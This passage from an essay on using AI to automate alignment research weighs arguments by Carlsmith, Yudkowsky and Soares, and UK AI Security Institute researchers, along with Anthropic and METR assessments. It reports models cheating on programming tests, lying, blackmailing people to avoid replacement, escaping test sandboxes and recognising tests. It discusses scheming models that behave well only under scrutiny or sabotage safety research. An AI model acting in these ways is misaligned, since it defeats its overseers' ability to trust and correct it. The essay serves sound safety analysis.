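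He sees three limits to this comfort. First, mistakes outside alignment work usually do less harm. A failed training run wastes money, while a flaw in the argument that a powerful system is safe could be impossible to undo. Second, the techniques may arrive late, because a company has more reason to automate capabilities research than biology during very fast AI progress. Third, companies might never develop them, and instead train models on tasks with clear scores until the models became generally capable enough to do everything else. That might require much more powerful models, which would be more likely to scheme.

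### Recognising a correct solution

In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can't tell which proposed solutions to the alignment problem are right. They think a real solution requires a much deeper understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years. They argue that an AI able to supply that understanding would be clever enough to deceive the people checking its work, who couldn't tell an honest solution from a trap.

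They also don't think that spotting mistakes would be enough. Suppose developers find a flaw in the AI's plan and ask for another, and keep doing so until they can't find any more flaws. The final plan may be sound, or it may be too complicated for them to find what is wrong with it, and they would stop asking in either case.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the field can recognise good plans even when humans write them in good faith and there are years to evaluate them. Part of their evidence is the attention given to Elon Musk's idea of a "truth-seeking" AI and Yann LeCun's idea of a submissive one, both of which they consider hopeless. Two plans from famous people are weak evidence about the judgement of alignment researchers as a group. The long disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is better evidence, since both were specialists and their colleagues had plenty of time to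 compare the arguments.

Carlsmith points out that anyone who thinks humans could eventually solve alignment alone already assumes they would recognise the solution. The research he wants from AI would also be only as good as the best human experts' work, so it should be much easier to judge than a superintelligence's. This is a good reply to someone who thinks unaided humans would succeed given enough time. It has less force against Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect that any AI able to help would already be dangerous.

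Even Yudkowsky makes an exception for interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, where he thinks people can verify that the results are good. If someone claims that a certain pattern inside a model makes it lie, others can alter the pattern and see whether the model stops lying. So his disagreement with Carlsmith is partly about how much of the remaining work resembles interpretability rather than a theory of intelligence.

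Omissions are especially hard to check for in research that people judge by argument. If an AI points out that a safety plan ignores some danger, a person can usually confirm that the danger is real, but if it reports that nothing is missing, the person may have nothing specific to check. Capabilities researchers face the same uncertainty about their plans, but they can tolerate it better because overlooking a way to make training more efficient only leaves their model worse than it could have been.

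### Using experiments to test the judges

Carlsmith's main reply to these worries is that people could automate empirical research first, since it is easier to check, and use it to find better ways of checking conceptual research.

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge AI's work. A person might listen to two AIs argue for opposite answers, or divide a hard problem into parts small enough to check one at a time. It isn't obvious that these methods work. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could judge new research in string theory, no matter how finely the task is divided. In 2020, the research organisation Ought tried splitting up coding tasks and found it less efficient than letting one person do the whole job.

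An experiment could test how well a given method helps people reach correct answers in a field they can't judge themselves. Suppose string theorists have recently established a new result. The experimenters need an AI that is good at string theory but has never seen this result, either because it came out after the AI's training data ends or because they removed it from the data. They recruit physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory papers well, and ask them to find the answer with the AI's help. Some of the physicists might question the AI freely, while others might watch a debate or check the argument in pieces. The experimenters then compare everyone's answers with the established result.

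The physicists are in roughly the position that alignment researchers will be in when an AI's work is too difficult for them to understand. The experimenters, however, know the right answer, so they can score each method by how often it leads people to the truth. Improving a method that can be scored is the sort of task agents have already done well on. Automated researchers could run the experiment on thousands of results from cryptography, computer science and mathematics, and invent new methods of judging research.

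The closest equivalents to conceptual alignment research have fewer known answers, but Carlsmith suggests several substitutes:

- Researchers could hide subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who miss them alone find them with AI help.
- They could ask an AI with no information about recent events to predict those events, and test whether a method of oversight makes the predictions more accurate.
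- They could build a simulated society, have people and AIs argue about how it will develop or what a new policy would do to it, and then run the simulation to see who was right.

A related approach is to test the AI itself. Suppose people can judge answers to physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three. They can train a model on problems of difficulty one and see whether it also gives honest, correct answers at difficulty two. If it does, they have some reason to trust it at difficulty three. Interpretability could add evidence by showing whether the model is trying to answer correctly. If interpretability were strong enough, people might trust work they couldn't judge directly.

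Carlsmith also doubts that building an alignment MVP requires great conceptual advances. People don't have to solve the open problems of physics to build an AI that does physics, and he is cautiously optimistic that alignment is similar. They would still have to weigh a lot of evidence to judge whether the MVP was safe, which is partly conceptual work, but he thinks humans could perhaps do most of that work themselves.

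### Where this plan could fail

A method for checking an AI's work in string theory may not work for alignment. String theory is highly mathematical, so an outsider can ask the AI to justify each step and can sometimes catch a contradiction. An argument about whether a future system will seek power has few steps that can be checked this way. Tests that use planted mistakes or expert consensus are closer to alignment in subject, but they have their own weaknesses. Researchers can only plant mistakes they already know how to make, and the mistakes that matter most in alignment may be ones that nobody has recognised. If researchers score methods by whether they reproduce expert consensus, they might select a method that also reproduces the experts' errors.

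The results of the experiments may also be discouraging. Africa reports that Google DeepMind's work on debate has progressed slowly despite a very strong team with access to automation. The team had problems that were hard to foresee, such as juries whose judgements were too closely correlated, and needed new benchmarks and datasets before it could improve the method. Africa nevertheless thinks that better ways to check claims about alignment would speed up conceptual alignment work more than anything else. If he is right, even modest progress on such checks could raise β noticeably.

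However good the results are, someone has to decide whether they apply to the case that matters. Even if debate leads people to the right answer on 95% of string theory problems, nobody can use that figure to calculate how often it will do so for arguments about superintelligence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* emphasises that many alignment tasks are hard to supervise for this reason.

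Scheming would undermine the plan more seriously. A scheming model could answer honestly when it suspected that experimenters knew the truth, and mislead them when they didn't. Studying its good behaviour more closely would then make them trust it more. Carlsmith accepts that tests of how honesty carries over to harder problems don't work on such models, so he prioritises detecting and preventing scheming.

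The good record of normal science is less reassuring here too, because scientists have rarely had to deal with brilliant colleagues who were trying to mislead them. Carlsmith wonders whether Einstein could have deliberately led physics in the wrong direction, or whether a team of slightly superhuman biologists could convince their field that they had cured cancer when they hadn't. He leaves both questions open, but thinks experiments and proofs would give a saboteur much less room to mislead people than verbal arguments do. If people had to use an AI that might be scheming, he would therefore be more hopeful about getting sound empirical research than sound conceptual research from it.

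## Errors that reviewers do not catch

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research done by AI agents could end in disaster even if the agents have no hidden objective. Developers who know they have failed to align the next system can hold it back. Bowkis and colleagues worry that developers could instead be convinced by research containing mistakes that nobody has noticed, and release a misaligned system.

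### How each generation helps assess the next

Bowkis and colleagues describe a version of the safety loop in which copies of Agent N work with human researchers to align Agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate from all the evidence of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers put Agent N+1 to work, partly on assessing Agent N+2. The hope is that if each step is small, the current agent will always be able to align the next one.

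An overall safety assessment can be a formal argument, a company's risk report or one person's judgement. It has to be calibrated and show that the risk is low. If developers assigned a 1% chance of scheming to each of many systems, about one in a hundred of those systems should be scheming. If Agent N+1 will do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

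A scheming Agent 0 could corrupt everything after it in the chain. Small risks also add up. If each new agent had a 1% chance of scheming despite a good assessment, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of the first ten was scheming (1 − 0.99^10).

Whether people can trust the assessments depends on the kind of work behind them. Bowkis and colleagues borrow Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can verify success, and fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't explain how. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so reviewers tend to make the same mistake and adding more reviewers doesn't help.

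An overall safety assessment requires at least two tasks of this kind. Researchers can't safely test for the worst behaviour directly, so they measure proxies, such as answers to honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and signals from inside the system. One task is to decide how much a good result on a proxy reveals about behaviour in the situations that matter. Another is to combine many such results, which is hard when they depend on one another.

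Work that looks like plain engineering also involves smaller judgements. An agent that tests a model for misbehaviour decides which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation, how to interpret an ambiguous response and what to report. People still make most of the big judgements. Later, agents might invent the measures and write the assessments, while people review the results as a funding body reviews work it has paid for. A flaw in a measure that an agent invented would then affect all the research aimed at improving results on that measure.

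In their blog account of Anthropic's August study, Chen and colleagues respond that they consider their own work comparatively safe to automate, because fixes are judged against a benchmark. In the revised paper, they acknowledge that benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. People therefore still have to judge what a score means, even if a benchmark can prevent mistakes about whether it went up.

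### Why errors in AI research may be harder to find

Human researchers misjudge proxies too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that reviewers will find such errors harder to spot in research done by AI.

One reason reviewers miss errors in agents' work is that developers train agents to win human approval. This training pushes them towards it more strongly than a career pushes a human researcher. Suppose an agent starts out prone to 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers recognise 80 of them. Training tends to remove those 80 and leave the other 20, so the reviewers then find almost nothing wrong even though the agent is still prone to mistakes.

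Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. That is easy to fix once somebody notices. But models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they might also recognise a test from details of wording that no human reviewer would check.

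Copies of the same model are likely to share their mistakes. A reader of Leike's *Alignment is not solved* commented that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different errors and criticise one another, not because individual scientists have great judgement. Leike suggests that models could repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition would expose a lucky result, but if every copy misunderstands what an experiment measures, each repetition will seem to confirm the same wrong conclusion. Developers could use models from several companies, but these learn from much of the same text and may still share some mistakes.

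A larger body of research is harder to check because its parts have more hidden connections, and reviewers who have to get through it quickly catch fewer mistakes.

The last reason applies mainly to superintelligence. A correct method for aligning a superintelligence might rest on arguments that people can't follow, because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or rules of thumb that an AI has learned from vast amounts of data. If such an argument were wrong, human reviewers would have no way to find the error.

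These are reasons to expect hidden errors, but they don't show how common such errors are. Current models oversell unfinished work and cheat more on harder tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Even if each paper is sound on its own, people can combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers by Agent N, each providing evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. They give no numbers, but invented ones show how large the mistake can be.

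Suppose developers start out thinking that Agent N+1 is as likely to be scheming as not, so the odds of scheming are 1 to 1. Each paper reports one test. An agent that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming agent passes half the time, so each pass halves the odds of scheming. If the ten tests are independent, the odds after ten passes are:

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024

That is a probability of 1/1,025, or about 0.1%.

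Now suppose that all ten tests rely on the same assumption. It might be the persona selection model, a theory that explains an AI assistant's behaviour by the human-like character it has learned to play. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and if it is, the tests detect nothing and a scheming agent passes them all. The probability that a scheming agent passes all ten is now:

0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

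An agent that isn't scheming still passes every time, so the odds of scheming are 0.101 to 1, which is a probability of 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. This is more than 90 times the first estimate, even though no paper misreported its results.

The ten passes are also evidence about the assumption itself. Tests that detect nothing always give reassuring results, so ten passes in a row raise the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to about 18%. If it is false, the chance of scheming is still 50%, which accounts for nearly all of the 9%. A quicker calculation that adds 90% of 0.1% to 10% of 50% gives only about 5% because it leaves out this update.

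More papers of the same kind would hardly help, as the table shows.

| Number of papers | Probability of scheming if the papers are independent | With a 1% chance that a shared assumption is false | With a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

Ten more papers would lower the probability in the last column by only a tenth of a percentage point. Dividing the original ten between two unrelated assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being false, would lower it to about 1.6%. AI labour makes it easy to produce many papers, but not necessarily papers that would fail for different reasons.

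Real research papers are connected in more complicated ways than this. Two papers that use the same technique for reading a model's inner workings are obviously linked, but others may share an assumption that nobody has written down. The links can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

Developers could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, but they would have to trust its choice. Safety engineers working on other complex systems have proposed using Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These diagrams can include only the connections that somebody has thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts tried to model how mortgage-backed investments might fail together, but they estimated the correlations from a period when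 house prices had only risen.

### Assessments that companies already make

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an overall safety assessment in this broad sense. Its case on misalignment rests on eight main claims. One is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment.

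A single problem could weaken several pieces of this evidence. Anthropic lists among the limitations that models may recognise more tests than it realises. If they do, both its alignment assessment and its record with earlier models would be less reassuring. Claude also reviewed the assessment, and may share blind spots with the models under review.

Outsiders can catch some weak arguments. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. But outsiders often have little to work with. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review of the August case relatively lightweight because they relied only on the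 company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter post from October, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

Combining evidence remains difficult even with better access. Anthropic shared extensive confidential material with METR for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which should be easier to establish than whether a model is scheming. Yet much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other experts can't check METR's conclusions against it.

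Anthropic describes a simpler oversight in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this set in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, but found no other case as serious.

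People corrected this mistake within weeks, partly because METR's request led them back to the records. It was also a factual mistake, and a transcript can show whether a model reached the internet. If Anthropic misjudged how much its safety tests reveal about future behaviour, finding missing transcripts would not expose the error.

### Whether mistakes come to light in time

Scientists have often misjudged evidence for decades and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity forced them to abandon the idea. Repeated testing corrects errors well in physics, but less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test conclusively.

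Physicists had a long time to correct their mistake about the aether, but developers who release a system based on a wrong safety assessment may not get another attempt. Bowkis and colleagues therefore conclude that agents have to make these judgements well the first time.

Leike is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he expects the automated alignment researcher to emerge from a series of small improvements, so that people can update their safeguards with each model. Anthropic's experience in 2025 supports this view. Early that year, Leike was worried enough about several leading models to write an internal memo. One tended to cheat on programming tests, another lied a lot, and most would blackmail people in experiments to avoid being replaced. Researchers added some fairly simple training data, and from September's Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, behaviour such as blackmail fell to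 almost zero in Anthropic's tests. The company also removed a dataset that had taught Claude Opus 4.5 to recognise tests, and the model then behaved better and was less likely to suspect it was being tested.

Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* that developers can probably use each aligned model to help supervise and align the next. He thinks models learn what is good from human writing, so it doesn't take much to steer a new one towards good behaviour. He cites an experiment by Cundy and Gleave in which training against a lie detector reduced a model's lies from 25% to 5%. He also argues that current models aren't clever enough to hide scheming in their written reasoning, where nobody has seen them plan a takeover. He says he is fairly but not fully convinced.

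This is good evidence that researchers can fix misbehaviour they can see, but weaker evidence about mistakes they can't see, because they measured the improvement with the same kinds of test that Bowkis and colleagues distrust. Leike calls Anthropic's automated audits very imperfect but still the best available measure of alignment. He expects that once people no longer understand what models are doing, improving alignment will feel like raising the score on a test they can't read and don't fully trust.

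It is hard to know whether the steps between models will stay small enough for people to catch hidden errors early. Models have gained roughly the same number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each year, but the length of task they can complete has grown exponentially. Neither measure shows how much harder each new model is to oversee. At some point, an agent might be able to build its successor but not align it, and if people couldn't tell that alignment had failed, they would go on to the next step.

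### Two ways to train better judgement

Developers can't rely on rewarding agents for judgements that people like, because human judges miss some errors themselves. Bowkis and colleagues consider two other approaches.

The first approach is to train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. For example, developers might want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can check its predictions against the actual results. But the agent would learn only what determines those results. If the tests don't measure honesty well, an agent that predicts them perfectly may still design a bad experiment. People would also struggle to notice, since they chose this method because they couldn't judge the experiments directly.

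Bowkis and colleagues argue that models' skill at writing is weak evidence that broad training on checkable tasks will produce good judgement everywhere, as some people expect. People can recognise good writing, so developers could train models on reliable human feedback, and the success of that training is weak evidence about tasks where the feedback is unreliable. They think generalisation could work if researchers understood it well enough to predict when a skill would carry over, or if researchers found a better way to check the difficult tasks.

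Scalable oversight attempts the latter, for example through debate between AIs or by splitting a hard question into easier ones. Irving, who helped invent debate, and his co-authors doubt that existing methods can handle an overall safety assessment.

Some of the smaller questions will still be hard. A judge might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model is to whether Agent N+1 is scheming, and experts could disagree about that just as they disagree about the whole assessment. Splitting the assessment up would still be useful if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but it isn't known whether this is true for alignment.

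The answers also have to be combined into an overall assessment. A typical debate protocol breaks a claim into the steps of a logical argument, so if every step is right, the conclusion is too. In an overall safety assessment, the parts are probabilities that depend on one another. In the example of the ten papers, human judges could evaluate every paper correctly but combine the results incorrectly, reporting a 0.1% chance of scheming when the true figure was 9%.

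Results so far are mixed. Leike reported in January 2026 that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing its scalable oversight research on them for much of the previous year. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks with known answers don't benefit from a model's reasoning, so the methods have little to improve. Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods had worked better than he expected, although researchers had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped.

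Leike also thinks automation could achieve a lot without solving this problem, since researchers spend only a small part of their time on decisions that require taste. But the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance. Someone could decide in an afternoon that ten papers were independent, and the whole assessment would depend on that decision.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several experiments that might help. In one, an agent would condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and researchers would score the new papers by how well another agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the originals. People could read the new papers properly, but if the originals all shared a false assumption, the new papers would probably repeat it.

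Another suggestion is to have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team use agents to look for them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a similar plan to give safety researchers faulty AI work without warning them and count how many flaws they catch. Researchers who miss fairly simple flaws can't be expected to find subtle ones. The plan's author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that a similar approach might.

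### Deliberate sabotage

A scheming AI researcher could sabotage alignment research or withhold its best work. Even if it were too weak to take over on its own, it might help build a more capable successor that shared its objective. Any later safety assessment that relied on its research could be worthless. According to frmsaul, GPT-6 Astra held back, but that alone doesn't show that the model had a hidden objective.

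Some checks work against both accidents and sabotage, because an independent reviewer may notice either kind of flaw. If agents make honest mistakes, people can closely examine a random sample of their work and estimate how many mistakes are in the rest. But a scheming agent might do good work whenever it expected close examination, making the sample misleading. Developers therefore need evidence about an agent's motives that doesn't come from the agent's own research.

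### Counting research that is wrong

The simple model of preparation treats all research as sound. In the earlier example, 600 researchers with an alignment multiplier of 2.5 did 7,500 researcher-years of work in five years, of which AI added 4,500. Suppose each result that AI adds has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are unrelated, the field loses about 450 researcher-years of work, leaving about 7,050 that are sound. If the only possible error is one that all of AI's results would share, there is a 90% chance that all 7,500 researcher-years are sound and a 10% chance that only the 3,000 from humans are.

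The average is the same in both cases, but the second is much more dangerous. Developers would see 7,500 researcher-years of apparently good work whether or not the shared assumption was true, and could release a system because they believed they were better prepared than they were. A higher β would make this worse, because more of the total would depend on AI's results.

Developers might instead learn that AI-made research is often unreliable, without knowing which results are wrong, and trust all of it less. One reader of the paper expects this to be the main effect, with millions of AI-written papers changing people's minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. If developers gave a researcher-year of AI work a third of the weight of a human one, the 4,500 AI researcher-years would count as 1,500, and the total including human work would be 4,500. The alignment multiplier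 would then be 1.5, and with a capability multiplier of 4, β would fall from 0.5 to about 0.17. Developers would be less likely to release a dangerous system by mistake, but they would lose two thirds of the preparation that AI was supposed to add.

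## Whether the labour arrives in time and goes to alignment

Sound results still have to arrive while people can act on them. AI labour can make up for years lost to short timelines only after AI greatly speeds up alignment research and before it becomes too dangerous to rely on. How much preparation AI adds depends on how long this period lasts and how much of the labour developers devote to alignment.

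### Why the usable period may be short

Carlsmith gives a reason to think that somebody will probably have an AI good enough at alignment research before anyone loses control of one. He thinks an AI able to take control from people would also be able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and would eventually need to solve the alignment problem for its own purposes. This doesn't show how long the period between the two will last, or that the AI's owners will get honest work out of it.

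The period between AI becoming useful for alignment research and the arrival of superintelligence may be short, mainly because alignment and capabilities research need much the same skills, so AI will probably become useful for both at about the same time. OpenAI, for example, wants to build one AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. On one rough estimate, once AI makes alignment research more than three times as fast, superintelligence will be only months or years away unless developers slow down together. Nobody knows whether the abilities that help with alignment will arrive before the dangerous ones.

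Developers have some influence over when the period opens. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work to train an AI on and few experts to give it feedback. Setting up the automation also takes a lot of tedious practical work. A company that neglected either could have a capable enough AI for months before getting good alignment research from it.

When the period ends depends partly on the evidence that an AI is safe. A cautious developer would stop relying on even a safe AI if nobody could show that it was safe, while a careless one might keep using an AI that had become dangerous. The period could also last longer for some kinds of work than for others. Carlsmith would consider using even a scheming AI for research that people can check very thoroughly, but only temporarily, and with the aim of soon being able to rule out scheming.

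### Multiplying time by share

Suppose AI labour equal to 10,000 human researchers is available for six months, which is 5,000 researcher-years. The alignment field gains 250 researcher-years if 5% of this labour goes to it, and 2,500 if half does. The 600 human researchers in the earlier examples would do 300 researcher-years of work in the same six months.

| Length of the usable period | 5% to alignment | 12% to alignment | 50% to alignment |
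|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 125 | 300 | 1,250 |
| 6 months | 250 | 600 | 2,500 |
| 1 year | 500 | 1,200 | 5,000 |
| 2 years | 1,000 | 2,400 | 10,000 |

Doubling either the length of the period or alignment's share doubles the total. A company can change the share by itself, but it can't do much alone about how soon its competitors build something dangerous.

The amount of AI labour would probably grow during the period. If it doubled to 20,000 researchers after six months, the second six months would provide 500 researcher-years at a 5% share, twice as many as the first. The last months would therefore be the most productive, but also the most dangerous. Even this much labour could not finish a piece of serial work that takes longer than the period.

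A calculation based on the number of AI chips in early 2023 suggests that even a few months' lead could be very valuable. In the scenario, a cautious group of developers is ahead of its rivals. They improve their AI until going further would be too dangerous, then stop and use all its labour for alignment until the others catch up. They have trained the model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips, and can run it on the same chips at about 20 million tokens (pieces of words) a second. If 100 tokens achieve as much as one second of a human researcher's work, each month of their lead provides roughly as much research as 15,000 people could do in 15 months.

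The figure of 100 tokens was more or less made up. If the real figure were 1,000, the group would get a tenth as much research. Human supervisors might not be able to keep up with so much work, and a rival that stole the model would immediately erase the lead. The developers would also have to stop at the right moment, when they would have the most to lose by stopping.

### Which field speeds up first

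If capabilities research became ten times as fast in 2030 and alignment research did so only in 2032, much of the useful labour might arrive too late. If alignment research sped up first, researchers could solve important alignment problems before anyone urgently needed the answers.

The forecast mentioned earlier, that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before most safety research does, comes from a scoring exercise. The forecaster chose five areas of each and rated them from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning AI could speed up the area more easily. To do this, the forecaster skimmed papers and read AI-generated reports about the daily work in each area, then combined the resulting ratings with ones from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving the human ratings more weight. The table shows the average scores.

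| Factor | Weight | Safety research | Capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on whether work succeeded | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Limited more by labour than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| More engineering than new insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Companies' incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
| Little danger of sabotage by a scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
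| Plenty of training data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Capabilities research has much better feedback than alignment research but needs more computing power, and these two factors, which have the most weight, nearly cancel out. Most of its remaining advantage comes from needing less insight, being less exposed to sabotage and offering companies more profit. Removing the scheming factor narrows the gap from 1.24 to 0.94, and the weight on computing power would have to more than double to close it. The result therefore doesn't depend on one exact weight, but the forecaster is very unsure of both the weights and the scores.

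The main exception is research into better algorithms for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a model. It scored only 5.37 because the experiments need many chips. Three areas of safety research scored higher: interpretability (5.53), AI control (5.78) and testing for dangerous capabilities (5.93). AI control aims to get safe work out of models that may be misaligned. Alignment theory came last, at 4.04. It needs hardly any computing power, but depends on insight and is very hard to check.

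A ranking doesn't show how far apart in time the two fields will be. If the usable period lasts two years, alignment research would still have plenty of time if it reached a tenfold speed-up three months after capabilities research, but a two-year delay could use up the whole period. The forecaster gives no dates, and accepts that one advance might speed up all ten areas almost together. The scores also leave out human bottlenecks and how easily researchers can divide up the work.

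A commenter raised a more specific objection, that feedback on capabilities may get slower. When a model can do tasks that take a week, testing a new version on such tasks will take a long time, unless developers find a quicker measure that predicts the result. Many alignment experiments might still take only minutes or hours. Slower tests wouldn't affect all capabilities research, because people who make training cheaper don't need to measure new abilities, and pre-training already has a quick measure of progress. But they could reduce capabilities research's biggest advantage, fast feedback, just as AI became able to help most with alignment.

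### How much AI speeds up research now

The most detailed evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, based on 11 weeks of study and interviews with about 15 employees. According to extracts in thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's best guess was that the pace of improvement had doubled since October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiplier were 1.3 or 3.

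*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI help.

If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, the capability multiplier is about 1.8, not 2. This only slightly raises the rough estimate of β based on the poll of Anthropic's alignment managers, to between about 0.1 and 0.4.

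METR may have overstated the acceleration. According to AP, the news agency, the acceleration might apply only to tasks that a computer or language model can grade, not to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. If so, the usable period could start much earlier for empirical alignment research than for conceptual research, while capabilities research kept accelerating.

Anthropic's own estimates were lower at first. Redwood Research quotes Anthropic's claim about its Mythos model that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company had observed. Redwood Research thought this was far too high, and guessed that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5.

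METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August edition. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

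Employees report much larger gains than these. The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Redwood Research guesses that if staff really worked 12 times as fast, the pace of progress would much more than double. Such answers are hard to interpret. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of the company's survey, and noted that earlier research had found it difficult to get accurate answers to similar surveys.

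Anthropic's automation index measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes. It uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). The 26% of work that Claude led in August was at AL4, meaning Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so AI at least collaborated on it and could do large parts under close direction. None was at AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that companies have no standard method for such measures and that AI systems may end up rating AI's work.

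In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic hasn't said how many human researchers they could replace, so this figure can't take the place of the 10,000 in the example above.

METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. If none appears, the usable period could begin soon, but the same acceleration could also end it quickly.

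### How much of the labour goes to alignment

The clearest published figures for how a company divides its resources also come from Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how they allocate computing power, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee their agents. Mint reports that from 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research.

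If 12% of the labour in the six-month example went to alignment, that would be 600 researcher-years, twice what 600 people could do in that time. At 6%, it would be 300. The true share for alignment could be lower, because safety work also includes areas such as preventing misuse, or higher, because Anthropic calls its estimates conservative. Computing power is also an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

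Safety's share of AI-driven research was about twice its share of all research, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that safety teams haven't been slow to use agents. But the gap may only reflect large training runs for new models, which lower safety's share of all research. Data from one week at one company also can't show whether safety's share will rise or fall as AI labour becomes more valuable. OpenAI did not keep its promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, which suggests that a company may not deliver the share it announces.

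Researchers outside the companies could direct some AI labour themselves. A commenter on the forum post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argued that no company keeps its best methods private for long, and that outsiders can use nearly the best models as long as one leading company sells access. These researchers wouldn't need to persuade any company's leaders that their work was worthwhile.

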